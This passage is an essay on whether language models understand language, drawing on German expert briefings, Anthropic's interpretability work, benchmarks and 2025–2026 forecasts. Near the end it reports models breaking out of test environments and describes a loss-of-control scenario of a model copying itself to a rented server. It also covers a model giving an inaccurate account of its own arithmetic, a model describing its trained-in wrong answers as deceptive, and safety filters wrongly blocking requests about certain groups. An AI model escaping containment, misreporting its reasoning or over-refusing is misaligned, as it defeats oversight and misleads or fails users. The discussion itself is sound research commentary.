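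Marc Toussaint of TU Berlin described an existing partial answer six days later in Science Media Center Germany's *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (2023), the transcript of a press briefing. He had worked with Google on PaLM-E, a language model whose input combines words with camera images and numbers for a robot's state. It can answer whether the robot can reach a certain object, which depends on the scene in front of it. That gives "salt" some connection to a shaker. But Toussaint said that PaLM-E learned nothing new after its training and would not make robots any better at brewing coffee.

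Kuhn also doubted that the approach could capture how people in a conversation know different things. We choose our words according to what we think the other person knows. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories. In one, somebody moves Anna's chocolate while she is out of the room, and the child has to say where Anna will look for it. At Science Media Center Germany's briefing *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on the ethics of generative AI in Stuttgart, said he had begun giving such tests to language models about five years earlier. He said the early models failed completely, GPT-3.5 did fairly well but was easy to trick, and the models of 2025 solved even very complicated versions at a level he called superhuman.

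So Kuhn was too pessimistic about what the models would be able to do. It is harder to say whether the tests show an internal model of other minds, because stories about misplaced chocolate are common in the training text.

Hinrich Schütze's "AI complete" remark contains the strongest argument against the view that language models are parrots, and one of Kuhn's examples illustrates it. Someone walks into a sports bar when the score is 1-0 and asks whether Bayern have been leading for long. Another guest says, "Handball penalty in the 6th minute." To predict that reply reliably, a program has to represent that a penalty can produce a goal and that the sixth minute was a while ago. But this argument is about a perfect predictor. Real models predict imperfectly, and a program can get quite far with shallow regularities, so one has to look at what a given model does.

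### Dallas, Austin and a rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a more readable substitute to imitate parts of the network. Its units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the name of a capital. For a given request, the researchers traced which features activated which others and drew the result as a diagram. They then strengthened or weakened the corresponding activity in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the diagram.

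In one example, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The diagram showed that the model used two routes to this answer side by side. One was a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which appear together in many texts. The other was a two-step inference, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for naming a capital, led to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople".

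In the second test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed.

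The program still produced one token at a time, but the early words of the line depended on a word several tokens away, so "it only predicts the next word" describes the output much better than the computation. The Dallas test is evidence for understanding in the second sense, an internal model, though on a small scale, because something in the network stands for Texas and replacing it changes the answer in the right way. Kuhn could still object that the Texas features connect to other words about Texas and not to the place. The experiments are not evidence for or against consciousness.

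There are several reasons to be cautious about these findings. The method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The substitute network captures only part of what the original computes. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though this is less worrying because the team intervened in the model rather than only describing it.

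To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once, one to estimate the sum and one to find its last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence, as are its claims about whether it understands something.

### What a new chess piece shows

Michael Franke, a linguist in Tübingen, told the August 2025 briefing that whether the models understand language depends on which theory of meaning one accepts, and he went through four theories.

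| Theory | The meaning of an expression is | Franke on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | the contexts in which it occurs | They have had this for a long time |
| Reference | what it describes in the world | Models that also learn from images and video may get there |
| Inference | everything that follows from it | Presupposes logic |
| Use | its role in dealings between people | Not a direct extension of the present path |

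The distributional theory underlies statistical semantics, Biemann's field. Franke thought the success of language models had taught philosophers something about this theory. But he thought use mattered most, because speaking commits people to things. If I promise to come to your barbecue and stay at home, you will want to know where I was. A chatbot can write the same promise, but no one can hold it to that promise, even if the chatbot can process pictures.

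Franke also described an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model only on sequences of chess moves. The model learned where the pieces stood and which moves were legal, although it had never seen a board. This is another case of an internal model arising from prediction. But Franke said that a person who knows chess can learn to use an invented piece from two or three examples, whereas this kind of system would need almost complete retraining.

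The comparison is a little unfair, because a person learning the new piece has a lifetime of other games and explanations to draw on, while the small model had seen only notation. Hagendorff replied that large models had acquired the ability to learn from a few examples without anybody planning it, and he was not sure that they would fail to learn a new rule in a game. He compared brains and language models to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly, but by quite different means.

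His group also trained a model on wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. When they asked the model about itself, it described its behaviour as deceptive, though no training example had contained such a description. Hagendorff called this a form of situational awareness. Franke said he would always add a caveat to such terms, because the model seemed to have this awareness but he did not know whether it did.

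### Predictions and results

The abstracts of Biemann's 2023 and 2025 lectures do not answer the question they raise about the coming years. His colleagues, however, made definite forecasts that can be checked.

In March 2023, Schütze disagreed with those who expected more data and bigger models to solve every problem. He thought size would not fix three faults: the models could not judge their own certainty, made things up, and could not explain how they had reached a decision. He expected researchers to spend the next ten to thirty years on fundamentally new approaches, perhaps combined with the existing technology.

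This prediction has held up fairly well on the causes but less well on the timing. Different training made newer models more cautious, and search further reduced invented facts, while size alone did neither. But both improvements came within three years and kept the language model at the centre. Judging by the carried one, the third fault has changed least.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 caused disappointment after talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Franke saw only a company refining its product. Hagendorff called the disappointment a mood swing and pointed to several years of steady improvement. Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen defined AGI as the full range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, and considered all existing systems very far from it. His main example was logical reasoning. He told Science Media Center Germany that GPT-5 was very bad at it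 compared with people, and that he saw no way for scaling or gradual improvement to ever give language models this ability.

Hoos's reason was that logical inference has strict rules, and a network that has learned probabilities isn't guaranteed to follow them. Other AI programs that do follow them verify the chips that language models run on, and in that narrow field they are far better than any team of humans.

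Fifteen months later the forecast looks wrong. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic relative of the well-known P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. It means, roughly, that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step by fixed rules.

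Lean is the kind of strict, rule-based software that Hoos was praising, so he could fairly say that such software still provides the guarantee. But AI models found the proof, which was the hard part. Franke had expected scientists to prefer the reverse arrangement, in which a rule-based system consults a neural network at selected points. He also doubted that combining the two would bring a great breakthrough within two or three years.

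Hoos's complaint about programming has held up better. He wanted code to be correct, secure and efficient, and said language models had big problems with all three. Hagendorff answered that machine-written code would eventually be clearly better than human code if the trend continued. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a model's changes to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That is far better than the middling software Franke had in mind in 2025, but about half the work is still not good enough.

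The broadest measure is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult questions from many disciplines that Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, the month of Biemann's second lecture. The best model at the time scored 8%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November 2026. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Fable 5.2 was allowed tools and Phan and colleagues had removed questions that the models of the day could answer, which kept the first scores low. Even so, such a large rise in under two years is much closer to Hagendorff's trend line than to stagnation.

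Exam questions have definite answers, so they are easy to grade and suitable for training by trial and reward. Exam results are weak evidence of whether a model would keep a promise or notice that the zoo has no koalas.

### Expectations in August 2026

A year after the dispute over GPT-5, the experts at the August 2026 briefing took capable models for granted and talked mostly about how independently the models act. Anne Lauscher, Biemann's colleague in Hamburg, told Science Media Center Germany that she expected autonomy to keep rising sharply because providers see money in it. By autonomy she meant that a system can choose its next steps, not that it has a will or consciousness of its own. Jonas Geiping observed that people keep changing what they count as autonomous. He said that half a year earlier the models could work on a task for perhaps a few hours, and now they could search for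 security holes for days or weeks, which would have surprised him and his colleagues a year before.

Lauscher and Geiping differed somewhat on where the danger comes from. Lauscher thought the risk arises from what people connect a model to and what they ask it to do, not simply from the model becoming more capable. A few years ago, nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools. Geiping insisted that ability matters too, since the models of six months earlier could not have broken out of the same test environment. Both conditions seem necessary, because a model can't break out without a connection to use and enough ability to find the security hole.

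Kristian Kersting thought the public discussion focused on the wrong thing. If a car went through the wall in a crash test and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety of the test rather than marvel at the car. He also pointed out that a model can explain how to bake a pizza but has no oven, so governments can regulate a good deal in the traditional way, by deciding where to allow such systems.

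When asked what a loss of control would look like, Geiping described a model copying itself from its own server to a rented one. Nobody had seen this happen, and he called it a question for the next year. He stressed that the recent incidents had caused no damage.

Lauscher's more immediate worry was that the models serve some people worse than others. Researchers can still measure gender bias in the best models, and the models work less well for people who speak a dialect. Safety filters can make this worse, because they more often wrongly block requests that mention certain groups. She also called for more independent tests, since most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies involved. Kersting wanted a German AI safety institute, modelled on the British one, to do this testing. Geiping hoped that AI safety would one day be like aviation safety, which works so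 well that passengers hardly notice it.

Biemann has no known written statement on the dangers of AI or its regulation. The Universität Hamburg teaching unit built around his video has students identify the risks themselves.
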